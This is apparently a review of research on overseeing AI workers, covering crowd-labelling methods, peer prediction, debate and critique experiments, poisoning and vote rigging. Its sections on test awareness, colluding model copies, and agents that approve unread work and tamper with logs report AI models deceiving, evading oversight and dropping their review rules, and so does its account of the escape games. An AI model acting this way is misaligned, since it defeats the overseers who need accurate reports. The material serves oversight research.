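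The researchers tested the method on real labels from crowd workers, after replacing some of the workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, while others guessed or mostly repeated the most common answer. When the job was to choose the better of two AI answers, the method scored a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of the older methods and 68% for Dawid and Skene's. The advantage was much smaller for labelling toxic comments, at 91% compared with 89%.

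The method works best when the requester uses the same model as the cheating workers, because a different model doesn't account for all the agreement that copying produces. It cannot reliably catch a worker who forms an honest opinion and then mixes it with the AI's. Zhang and colleagues treated all the original workers as honest, but some may have been careless too, which would make the method look worse than it is.

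### Peer prediction between language models

Peer prediction can also score AI models when nobody has the answers. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) did this for models that write peer reviews. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extended the idea to training. Several models answer a question, and a small referee model estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the referee has just read gets the score

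ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

If the referee's estimate rises from 10% to 40%, the score is 1.39. If a misleading answer lowers it from 10% to 5%, the score is −0.69. An honest answer only has to help the referee more than a deceptive one in predicting what the other models wrote, so the referee does not have to identify which answer is right.

In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the referee had only 135 million parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter judge grade the answers directly worked less well. In other tests, judges that graded answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer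 prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the referee.

According to the researchers, a weak referee cannot work out the answer itself, so it depends heavily on what it has just read. Honest answers therefore help it a lot and deceptive ones do a lot of damage, which makes the two easier to tell apart. A stronger referee relies less on the other answers. With a 7-billion-parameter referee, the correlation between scores and accuracy was −0.16, compared with 0.24 when a judge of that size graded answers directly. A developer with a capable, trustworthy judge may therefore do better by having it grade answers directly.

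The scores were also much more useful in some subjects than in others. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Peer prediction also depends on most of the models being honest. In one test with four models, lying earned more than honesty when at least two of them lied. With a much smaller referee, honesty still tended to earn more when two lied, but results were mixed when three did. The mathematical guarantee covers only a model that starts lying while the others stay honest. Copies of one model are likely to change their behaviour together, and they may share many signals that take them little effort to pick up but that no person would notice.

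### Test questions for an AI

A developer who has questions with known answers can test an AI worker far more thoroughly than a requester could test a person, because the AI can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. By the same calculation as for a random audit, about 3,000 answers without an error would show with 95% confidence that the AI errs less than once in a thousand.

There may be no answer key for tasks that no overseer can solve, but sometimes the developer can create one. For example, an engineer can insert a bug into a working program and ask an AI reviewer to find it, or give the same program to human reviewers to measure how often they notice the bug. The engineer knows where the bug is, even if they couldn't have written the whole program. But a planted bug may be easier to find than the subtle ones that programmers and AI models leave by accident.

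Test questions also have to look like real work. In reCAPTCHA, both words came from scanned text that software had failed to read, so visitors could not easily tell which one was the test. An AI's tests are often tidier than its real jobs, with a clear question, a short set of files and an invented company. Suppose an AI takes a harmful shortcut on 10% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does 90% of the time. In 100 tests, a developer will see one harmful shortcut on average instead of ten. Training could produce this behaviour without any scheming by the AI, by teaching it to be more careful in situations that look like tests.

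Recent models recognise tests more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a cybersecurity test in which one of Anthropic's Claude models had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

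A developer can make tests more realistic by reusing old jobs whose results are now known, such as a program whose bugs were found after months of use. Random audits of real work are more realistic still, because there is no separate test for the AI to recognise. However, the AI may still behave differently if it can tell that a job is too unimportant or too difficult for anyone to audit.

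## Dishonest and colluding workers

Adversarial workers, unlike careless ones, want the combined answer to come out a particular way. A company may want bad reviews for a rival's product, and students grading one another may want higher marks for their friends. Such people will put effort into looking honest, so the checks that catch careless workers often miss them.

### Kinds of dishonest worker

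*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a 2024 survey, separates adversaries from spammers, who answer at random. Spammers are the easiest to handle because their answers don't depend on the truth, so they are as likely to approve a wrong answer as a right one. Weighted voting therefore gives their votes almost no weight, and they do real harm only where every vote counts equally.

A worker who is consistently wrong does more damage to a simple majority vote than one who answers at random, because each wrong vote cancels an honest one. But once the requester identifies a worker who is wrong 90% of the time and reverses their verdicts, that worker is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, so a clever adversary avoids being wrong too often.

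Workers are harder to deal with if they pass the test questions, build up a good record and lie only about the few items they care about. If a reviewer with 90% accuracy lies about 5 answers out of 1,000, their accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point and their weight only from 2.20 to 2.14, so the lies count almost as much as honest votes. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) offers a partial remedy, which accepts the majority's answer if the majority is so large that it must include honest workers, and otherwise may ask a trusted judge. Adversaries who answered wrongly are then removed, and the rest have to answer correctly to stay. This limits the damage over many items, but it gives less protection against someone who needs only one successful lie.

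A Sybil attacker, one person who controls many accounts, can get around limits on votes per account and replace any account that the requester bans. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) looked for such accounts in ERC-8004, a system for rating AI agents on public blockchains. ERC-8004's only defence stops an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but an owner can use another account. The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts appeared to share a source of funds, and these made up 59% to 91% of reviewers on the three blockchains they studied. Shared funding does not prove that one person owns the accounts, but many agents had no ratings left once the researchers removed ratings from flagged reviewers.

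A group of workers can coordinate their answers. If each is a real person with one account, identity checks don't stop them. They can also defeat methods that score workers by agreement, including peer prediction and Dawid and Skene's method, because they agree with one another so often.

### How colluders make honest workers look unreliable

In this example, five reviewers judge ten answers as right (R) or wrong (W). A, B and C are honest, and each makes two mistakes. D and E have agreed to approve answers 1 and 2, which are both wrong, and judge the other eight correctly. All five reviewers are therefore 80% accurate.

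| Answer | Truth | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | R | W | W | R | R | R | R |
| 2 | W | W | W | W | R | R | W | R |
| 3 | R | W | R | R | R | R | R | R |
| 4 | W | W | R | W | W | W | W | W |
| 5 | R | R | W | R | R | R | R | R |
| 6 | R | R | R | W | R | R | R | R |
| 7 | W | W | W | R | W | W | W | W |
| 8 | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R |
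| 9 | W | W | W | W | W | W | W | W |
| 10 | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R |

D and E win the majority vote on answer 1, because A happens to make the same mistake, but lose on answer 2. The requester then applies the simple version of Dawid and Skene's method. A, D and E each agree with the majority on nine answers, so each gets a weight of 2.20. B and C each agree with it on only seven, so each gets a weight of 0.85. D and E now win on answer 2 too, by 4.39 to 3.89. In the next round, D and E appear to be right 100% of the time, A 80%, and B and C only 60%. A requester who trusted these figures would probably dismiss B and C.

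*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) reports a larger experiment with 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Weighted voting became less accurate than a simple majority vote once saboteurs made up around 30% of the crowd. Two probabilistic methods stayed accurate up to around 35%, although their results varied more from run to run as saboteurs increased.

The pattern of agreement can sometimes expose colluders. Two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time and err independently should agree on about 68% of a long list of answers. D and E would agree with A, B and C at about that rate, but with each other 100% of the time. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) tests a method that fits the pattern independent workers would produce while limiting how much corrupt workers distort the fit. It was the only method tested that still worked when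 about half the workers were corrupt, but it did less well on a dataset where the ordinary workers were unreliable too. Colluders can also hide by occasionally disagreeing about answers that don't matter to them.

### When most workers are dishonest

A crowd in which most people lie, and coordinate their lies, might seem useless. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that it can still pick out good items if the requester, whom they call the manager, personally judges some of them. The dishonest workers may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The procedure has four steps:

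1. Each worker rates a random selection of the items.
2. Software looks for large groups of workers whose ratings fit the same ranking.
3. The manager rates a random selection of items after the workers have finished, so that nobody can adapt to the manager's ratings.
4. The software keeps the workers whose rankings best match the manager's ratings, and uses them to choose the items.

This works because reliable workers roughly agree with one another, so they form one large group. If they are 20% of the crowd, at most four other groups can be as large, however many workers there are. The manager then only has to judge enough items to tell which of the five groups to believe.

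In a large crowd, two workers rarely rate the same item, so the software estimates the missing ratings by assuming that the full table contains only a few distinct patterns. It also allows every worker the same number of top choices. Otherwise, a spammer who gave the highest rating to half the items could have more influence than an honest worker who gave it to a tenth of them.

Let *α* be the share of workers who are reliable, and *β* the share of items that the manager wants to select. Quality runs from 0 to 1. With 99% probability, the average quality of the selected items is at most *ε* below that of the best possible selection. If there are as many items as workers, the number of ratings required grows in proportion to

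1/(*βα*^3*ε*^4) for each worker, and ln(1/(*αβε*)) / (*βε*^2) for the manager

The number of items that the manager and each worker must rate doesn't depend on the size of the crowd, but it can be large. If 20% of workers are reliable and the manager wants the best half of the items, with an *ε* of 0.1, the manager has to rate about 920 items and each worker 2.5 million, leaving out constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues think that workers could probably rate fewer, but that the manager's number is close to the minimum for any method. The theorem is more useful as a proof that an honest minority can help than as a practical method.

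When reliable workers are a minority, the manager's ratings are necessary. Dishonest workers could imitate the reliable ones but shuffle the items, rating item 7 as a reliable worker would rate item 12, for example. Both groups would then be equally consistent, and the workers' ratings alone could not show which group to believe, so someone has to look at the items. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), by the same three researchers, applies this idea to other kinds of data. Software reduces a mostly untrustworthy dataset to a short list of possible conclusions, and a small amount of verified data shows which one is right.

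The main difficulty for oversight is that the theorem defines "quality" as the manager's own opinion. An AI's error that convinces the manager counts as a good answer, and the workers who notice it look less reliable. The theorem also requires reliable workers' errors to be independent, and the errors of an AI's overseers often aren't.

Its guarantee is also weak for an AI that is usually right. An *ε* of 0.1 allows a tenth of the selected answers to be worthless, but only 5% of the answers in the running example were wrong before anyone checked them. Lowering *ε* to 0.01 would multiply the manager's work by more than 100 and each worker's by 10,000.

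### Rigged votes on public rankings

Companies have a strong motive to manipulate public rankings of AI models, which depend on large crowds of volunteers. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Software converts the votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks on a leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes, using 1.7 million real votes. Moving one of the top five models by one place usually took between a few hundred and 1,300 dishonest votes. The attacker first had to work out which models had written the answers, which was possible with over 95% accuracy. Without defences, the whole attack would have cost at most about $440. The leaderboard's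 own team took part in the research and knew of no real attempts at the time.

Votes about other models also affect a model's rank, because all the scores depend on one another. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used this to raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that some rankings are so close that removing 0.003% of the votes could be enough to change the order at the top.

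A larger crowd gives only limited protection against dishonest votes. In tests on about 100,000 votes, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that raising a model two or three places took dishonest votes amounting to less than 2% of the total, and that the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. They also tested a form of manipulation that requires no dishonest votes, in which a model's supporters ask questions in a language or subject where it does well, then vote sincerely. This raised some models by as much as 15 places, and checking whether voters are honest would not catch it. The same could happen in oversight if someone with an interest in the result chose which tasks people judged.

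Defences raise the price of an attack. In one simulation by Huang and colleagues, moving the second-ranked model to first took 696 votes. But the site chooses which models to show, so the attacker had to request 45,000 pairs of answers to find enough that included the right model. If the site counted only votes on questions that nobody had asked before, each pair would cost the attacker about $2.20, and the whole attack would cost about $99,000. This defence would not stop a company that can recognise its own model's answers.

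Other defences have drawbacks for honest users. Requiring a login makes extra accounts more expensive, but people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. Adding random noise to the published scores helps the site catch attackers who copy the public ranking to look normal, but it makes the ranking less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted past results. Their strictest filter cut the attacker's gain only from about ten places to six or seven, and such filters also discard honest votes for an underdog. Huang and colleagues accept that nobody can fully stop an attacker with enough money to hire real voters.

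### Corrupted labels in training

Dishonest labels can change what a model does when it is trained on people's preferences. Early studies reached different conclusions about how many such labels this takes. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) found training on human feedback "surprisingly robust" to mislabelled answers, perhaps because it already has to work with labels from honest people who disagree.

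*SAFER* (2025) cites two other experiments that needed very little corrupted data. One planted a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, by corrupting 0.5% of the data. The other manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the labels. The first experiment trained the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, which may be part of the reason it needed so little.

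An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal corrupted training data. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that reward models trained on corrupted data were about as accurate on clean comparisons as models trained on uncorrupted data.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, trained a small language model on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which were corrupted. When the researchers inserted the corrupted examples directly, the model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%. A simulated user who could only write requests and rate the replies also made the model output false facts and insecure code.

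One person would rarely supply 10% of the ratings on a popular service, but Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data. If so, having many honest users would not be enough to make a large service safe.

Some people distort their ratings to make the model suit their own tastes, without meaning any harm. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that existing training methods are vulnerable to this. It also proves that a method that removes every incentive to distort ratings may, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit, where *k* is the number of people giving feedback. With five people, that is 20%. Roughly speaking, such a method has to follow one particular person or choose between two options fixed in advance, and either can be a poor choice for everyone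 else.

### Copies of one model

Defences against dishonest crowd workers depend on the workers being separate people with separate interests. Logins help because it is hard for one person to pose as a thousand, and large conspiracies are rare because strangers are hard to organise and any of them might expose the plan. But a hundred copies of one AI model resemble one person with a hundred accounts, because they share the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If one copy would lie in a certain situation, the others probably would too, so the share of reliable workers on such a panel is likely to be close to either 0% or 100%.

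Copies of a model may also be able to collude without communicating. D and E had to agree on which answers to approve, but two copies of a dishonest model could each think of the same rule, such as approving anything written in their own style. Developers also can't assume that isolation will work. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated.

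Agents can start approving each other's work unchecked without meaning to deceive anyone. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that ran on the same model and worked together for ten rounds. In each round, each agent did a task and then judged the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept the work only after reading its complete log. In the main test, the logs were too long to send, so the agents should have rejected everything.

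The feedback encouraged the agents to do the opposite. The work was correct about 87% of the time, so an agent that followed the rule usually learned that its verdict had been wrong. In the notes they kept between rounds, the agents gradually talked themselves out of following the rule. Both agents accepted unread work in 65.0% of rounds. In an earlier study of ten models, this happened at some point in 93.6% of runs.

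The running example has the same incentive, because a reviewer who approves everything unread is right more often than one who reads. A developer could add a penalty for approving bad work, but it has to be large. If a correct verdict earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, the extra penalty must exceed 11 points when 87% of the work is good, and 36 points when 95% is.

Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents to base their acceptance on evidence. An agent always lost a point for accepting work without its log, even if the work was good. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted unread work fell to 1.0%. Their performance on their own tasks did not detectably decline, and they still accepted work when the log arrived. This reward was easy to apply because software could check whether the log had arrived, but it is much harder to check whether an overseer has understood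 a long proof.

One advantage a developer has over a requester on Mechanical Turk is that the developer can record everything an AI reads and writes, while the requester sees little more than the finished answers. But someone has to read the records, and copies of an AI that collude without communicating leave no messages to find. Greenblatt also reports that the agents in METR's investigation tried to tamper with logs.

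Replays are probably more useful. A developer can return a model to the moment before a verdict, change one detail and run it again. For example, the developer could show a hundred copies the same faulty program, telling half that another copy wrote it and half that a person did. If 60% of the first group approve it and only 30% of the second, the model is favouring its own copies. Nobody can run this test on a human worker, who would remember the first attempt. A model that recognises its own style may disregard the stated author, but the developer can have another model reword the program first.

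The developer also controls what each copy sees. Hiding who wrote an answer and rewording it make it harder for copies to recognise one another's work or pass hidden signals. Erasing their memory between tasks can also help. The earlier study that Luo and colleagues build on found that limiting the agents' history reduced collusion, but agents need their memory to do long projects well.

Random audits also need fewer checks when the workers are copies of one model. If every copy lies in 1% of cases, about 300 random checks spread across all the copies have a 95% chance of including a lie, and one confirmed lie is evidence against every copy. With a hundred unrelated people, a requester would need about 300 checks on each person, or 30,000 in total, for the same chance of catching any particular person who lies that often. The reduction depends on the copies behaving alike and on having a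 judge who can recognise a lie.

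## Experiments in which weaker judges check stronger AI

Random audits and test questions depend on a judge who can recognise a bad answer. Since 2022, researchers have tested how well people and weaker AI models can judge a model that knows more than they do.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model. They can question it, prompt it in different ways or retrain it, but they may not use help from experts, including anything experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts score the result. If it is poor, the researchers change the method and try again, until they have one that non-experts could trust on a task that nobody can score.

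Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any doctor could read, along with outdated studies and bad advice from social media. The test is whether people without medical training can get only sound advice from the model, without consulting a doctor or textbook.

Most experiments simplify the setup by using questions with known answers instead of experts. Researchers also have to put the judge at a disadvantage to the AI. They can let the AI read a text that the judge can't see, recruit judges who know little about the subject, or use a smaller model as the judge.

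### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind at Anthropic. Ten people, five for each of two tasks, each answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a chat assistant that often made mistakes and 100 without it. One task used exam questions from the MMLU collection. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story.

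The researchers excluded one person per task who had done much better alone than the others and had beaten the model. Such a person doesn't represent a weaker overseer well, but excluding them may have made the assistant look more useful than it was.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
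| The model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| The model, using its best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant did better than either people or the model alone. But this doesn't prove that they could tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guesses among four options on the rest. That person would score about 57% alone, as the participants did. If they accepted the model's answer instead of guessing, and it was right 57% of the time on those questions, they would score

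0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which is almost exactly what people with the assistant scored.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found signs of this strategy, in which people answer what they know and defer to the assistant on the rest. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to be right. The strategy explains less of the result for the stories, where the same calculation predicts 72%. There, people could ask the assistant for a quotation and look it up in the text. The strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so it should help less as models improve.

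### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to give the judge more information. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks one. They assumed that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

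The first tests with people found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid freelance writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about QuALITY stories (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between two answers. Workers were right 63% to 70% of the time with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding quotations from the story raised this to between 72% and 74%. When workers also saw the writers' arguments, they scored 68% to 72%, so the arguments were no help beyond the quotations.

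The writers had not replied to each other, which might have been the problem. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments, raised the time limit to five minutes and kept only the best 16 of 32 judges. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading both rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

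Debate did much better in a study by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters were language models that could read the story, while the judges could not. Software marked the quotations that matched the text, so judges knew which were genuine. The researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their choices.

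| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model standing in for the judge rated highest. This made model judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. In consultancy, it made them less accurate. Selecting an AI for persuasiveness may therefore lead to worse verdicts unless another AI argues the other side.

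Much of the benefit of debate may come from hearing both sides, even if they never respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads separate arguments for the two answers. On easy questions, a model judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with one consultant. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%, so replies may help more on hard questions.

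### Whether hidden text is a fair substitute for lower ability

In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, quotations helped but arguments did not. The judges in the study by Khan and colleagues could see the story only through quotations, so debate may have helped them mainly by finding the right passages. Showing judges the relevant sentence is enough when they lack only the text, because they understand it as well as the debater does. But a judge who lacks the ability to check a proof may read every line and still not see which step is wrong, in which case quotations won't help.

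Hiding text is therefore a reasonable way to study outputs that are too numerous to check, but a poor way to study outputs that are too difficult to check. A person supervising an AI agent that has read 10,000 files is in much the same position as Khan's judges, and two agents with opposite incentives could point that person to the files that matter.

A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind supports this distinction. Weak language models judged debates between stronger ones on tasks that included reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. According to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was little better than asking the judge model for the answer directly. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the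 debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

Other ways of creating a gap also have problems. A smaller model used as the judge is weaker in many respects, as a person would be next to a very capable AI. But developers have mostly trained it to answer questions, so it may judge debates badly for reasons that don't apply to people. It may also already know the answer. People who know little about a subject are more realistic judges, but researchers can use them only for questions that experts can still answer.

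### AI critiques

Critique is a simpler form of help than debate. One model writes an answer, another lists possible faults in it, and the judge decides whether the faults are real. This resembles Find-Fix-Verify, with the critic in the Find stage and the judge in the Verify stage.

OpenAI researchers trained models to critique summaries in 2022 and computer code in 2024. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both projects found that the critiques helped people notice flaws, but the models also reported problems that did not exist. The 2022 project found that larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to critique.

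Invented faults can be harmful when most answers are right. Suppose a critic helps the reviewer in the running example catch 90% of wrong answers instead of 70%, but also leads the reviewer to reject 15% of right answers instead of 10%. The reviewer would catch 10 more wrong answers and reject about 48 more right ones.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers when the judge can see everything. They used programming problems and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all of which software could score. The critic was free to agree with the answer. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the answer, which argued that the answer was right.

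In three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Most of the improvement came from the judge noticing more wrong answers. A simpler prompt halved the gain for one of these pairs. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs with no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less of the work once it had a critique to read. Five pairs are too few to support a general rule, but a developer can measure both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate with rebuttals and cost less.

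### Confirmation bias

In most of these experiments, the consultant was wrong half the time, so judges had good reason to doubt it. Real AI models are usually right, and people know this. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. This baseline is harder to beat because judges can often do well by accepting everything the model says.

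Recchia and colleagues tested people under these conditions and told them the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. The model's own first answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting them.

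Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference in overall accuracy was not significant. They did clearly better on the questions that the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

The second study gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone read GPT-4's answer to each question, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list by GPT-4 of points to look into. People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%. A separate group of ten who did their research without any AI also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main study.

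After doing their research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of later participants, whom Recchia and colleagues offered $15 for each correct answer. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants chose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed in a single word. The model's answer explained the whole sentence. Someone who looked up the word for "funeral" would find that the model was right about it and might trust its conclusion more. But that word appeared in both translations, so checking it didn't help in choosing between them. An overseer could make the same mistake with a long report by confirming twenty correct facts but not checking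 the one the conclusion depends on.

A developer can reduce this bias by having overseers judge a question before they see the AI's answer, or by asking them to check only the claims that would change the verdict. Neither method will help much if overseers can guess the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone who is asked whether a powerful model is truthful about its goals already knows how the model will answer.

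### New trials with human judges

Judges also have beliefs before any AI gives them an answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19 claims with people who held different views about the disease. With debate, the human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and language models imitating people with various backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5%.

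Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects for a trial with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about technologies and discoveries such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each pair, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each defending one statement. The judges knew little about the subject, but the researchers did not hide any text from them. Each judge chose the statement they thought was true, read one debate and chose again.

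Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with about 21% switching to the right answer and 4% to the wrong one. Among 80 who talked to a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The improvement is encouraging, but it partly reflects the debate group's low starting point. With groups this small, the nine-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing between two statements. Another 127 people read debates before discussing them in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading, which is better evidence that people can learn from a debate.

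Some of the false statements were also easy to refute. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater defending the false statement had to argue that nobody had built reliable supersonic aircraft, and its opponent could answer by mentioning Concorde. A false claim about a difficult technical question may not be so easy to refute.

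Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. When the researchers planted no beliefs in them, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and Google's small Gemma model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude's decline was not quite statistically significant. Most of these models already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

### How success changes as the gap widens

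Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the AI gets stronger. They had many pairs of language models play four games in which one model oversees and the other tries to get past it. From the results, they gave each model two Elo ratings, one for its skill on each side. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, a 400-point lead means about a 91% chance of winning. They then compared these ratings with each model's Chatbot Arena score, a rough measure of general ability that uses the same scale.

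The researchers used the fitted ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify and vote out one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

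Debate looks much better than the other games only because a judge who guesses at random would be right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the others almost never wins. As the gap grew, the estimates for the other games fell further, but debate stayed near 50%.

These figures already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but every step has to work. Suppose the game favours the overseer, so that it would beat an equally capable opponent 91% of the time. Across a 400-point gap, it would win 50% of the time in one step. With two steps of 200 points, it would win each 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, it would win each 85% of the time but all four only 52% of the time.

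The effect of greater ability depended on the game. In debate, stronger judges did better but stronger debaters did not, which suggests that a capable judge might withstand very persuasive AI. Recchia and colleagues doubt this interpretation because the questions stayed equally difficult, so a stronger judge might simply have known more of the answers. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. But the stronger attackers succeeded because they wrote more working backdoors, which were no harder to notice.

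The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told the models to deceive, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The percentages are therefore rough estimates for particular games and don't measure the chance of controlling a future AI.

Research on people working with AI shows a similar decline. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It found that people and AI together usually beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best at a moderate gap, where the debaters know more than the judge but the judge can still follow them. This is a guess, because Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap directly.

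### Several judges on the same question

This research has made little use of crowd methods. Nearly all of these experiments measured one judge at a time, and none divided the checking of a long answer among several people. The closest work is the DeepMind fact-checking study, which sent doubtful sentences to groups of workers, and the work on specialists who rule out answers, which simulated the specialists' verdicts.

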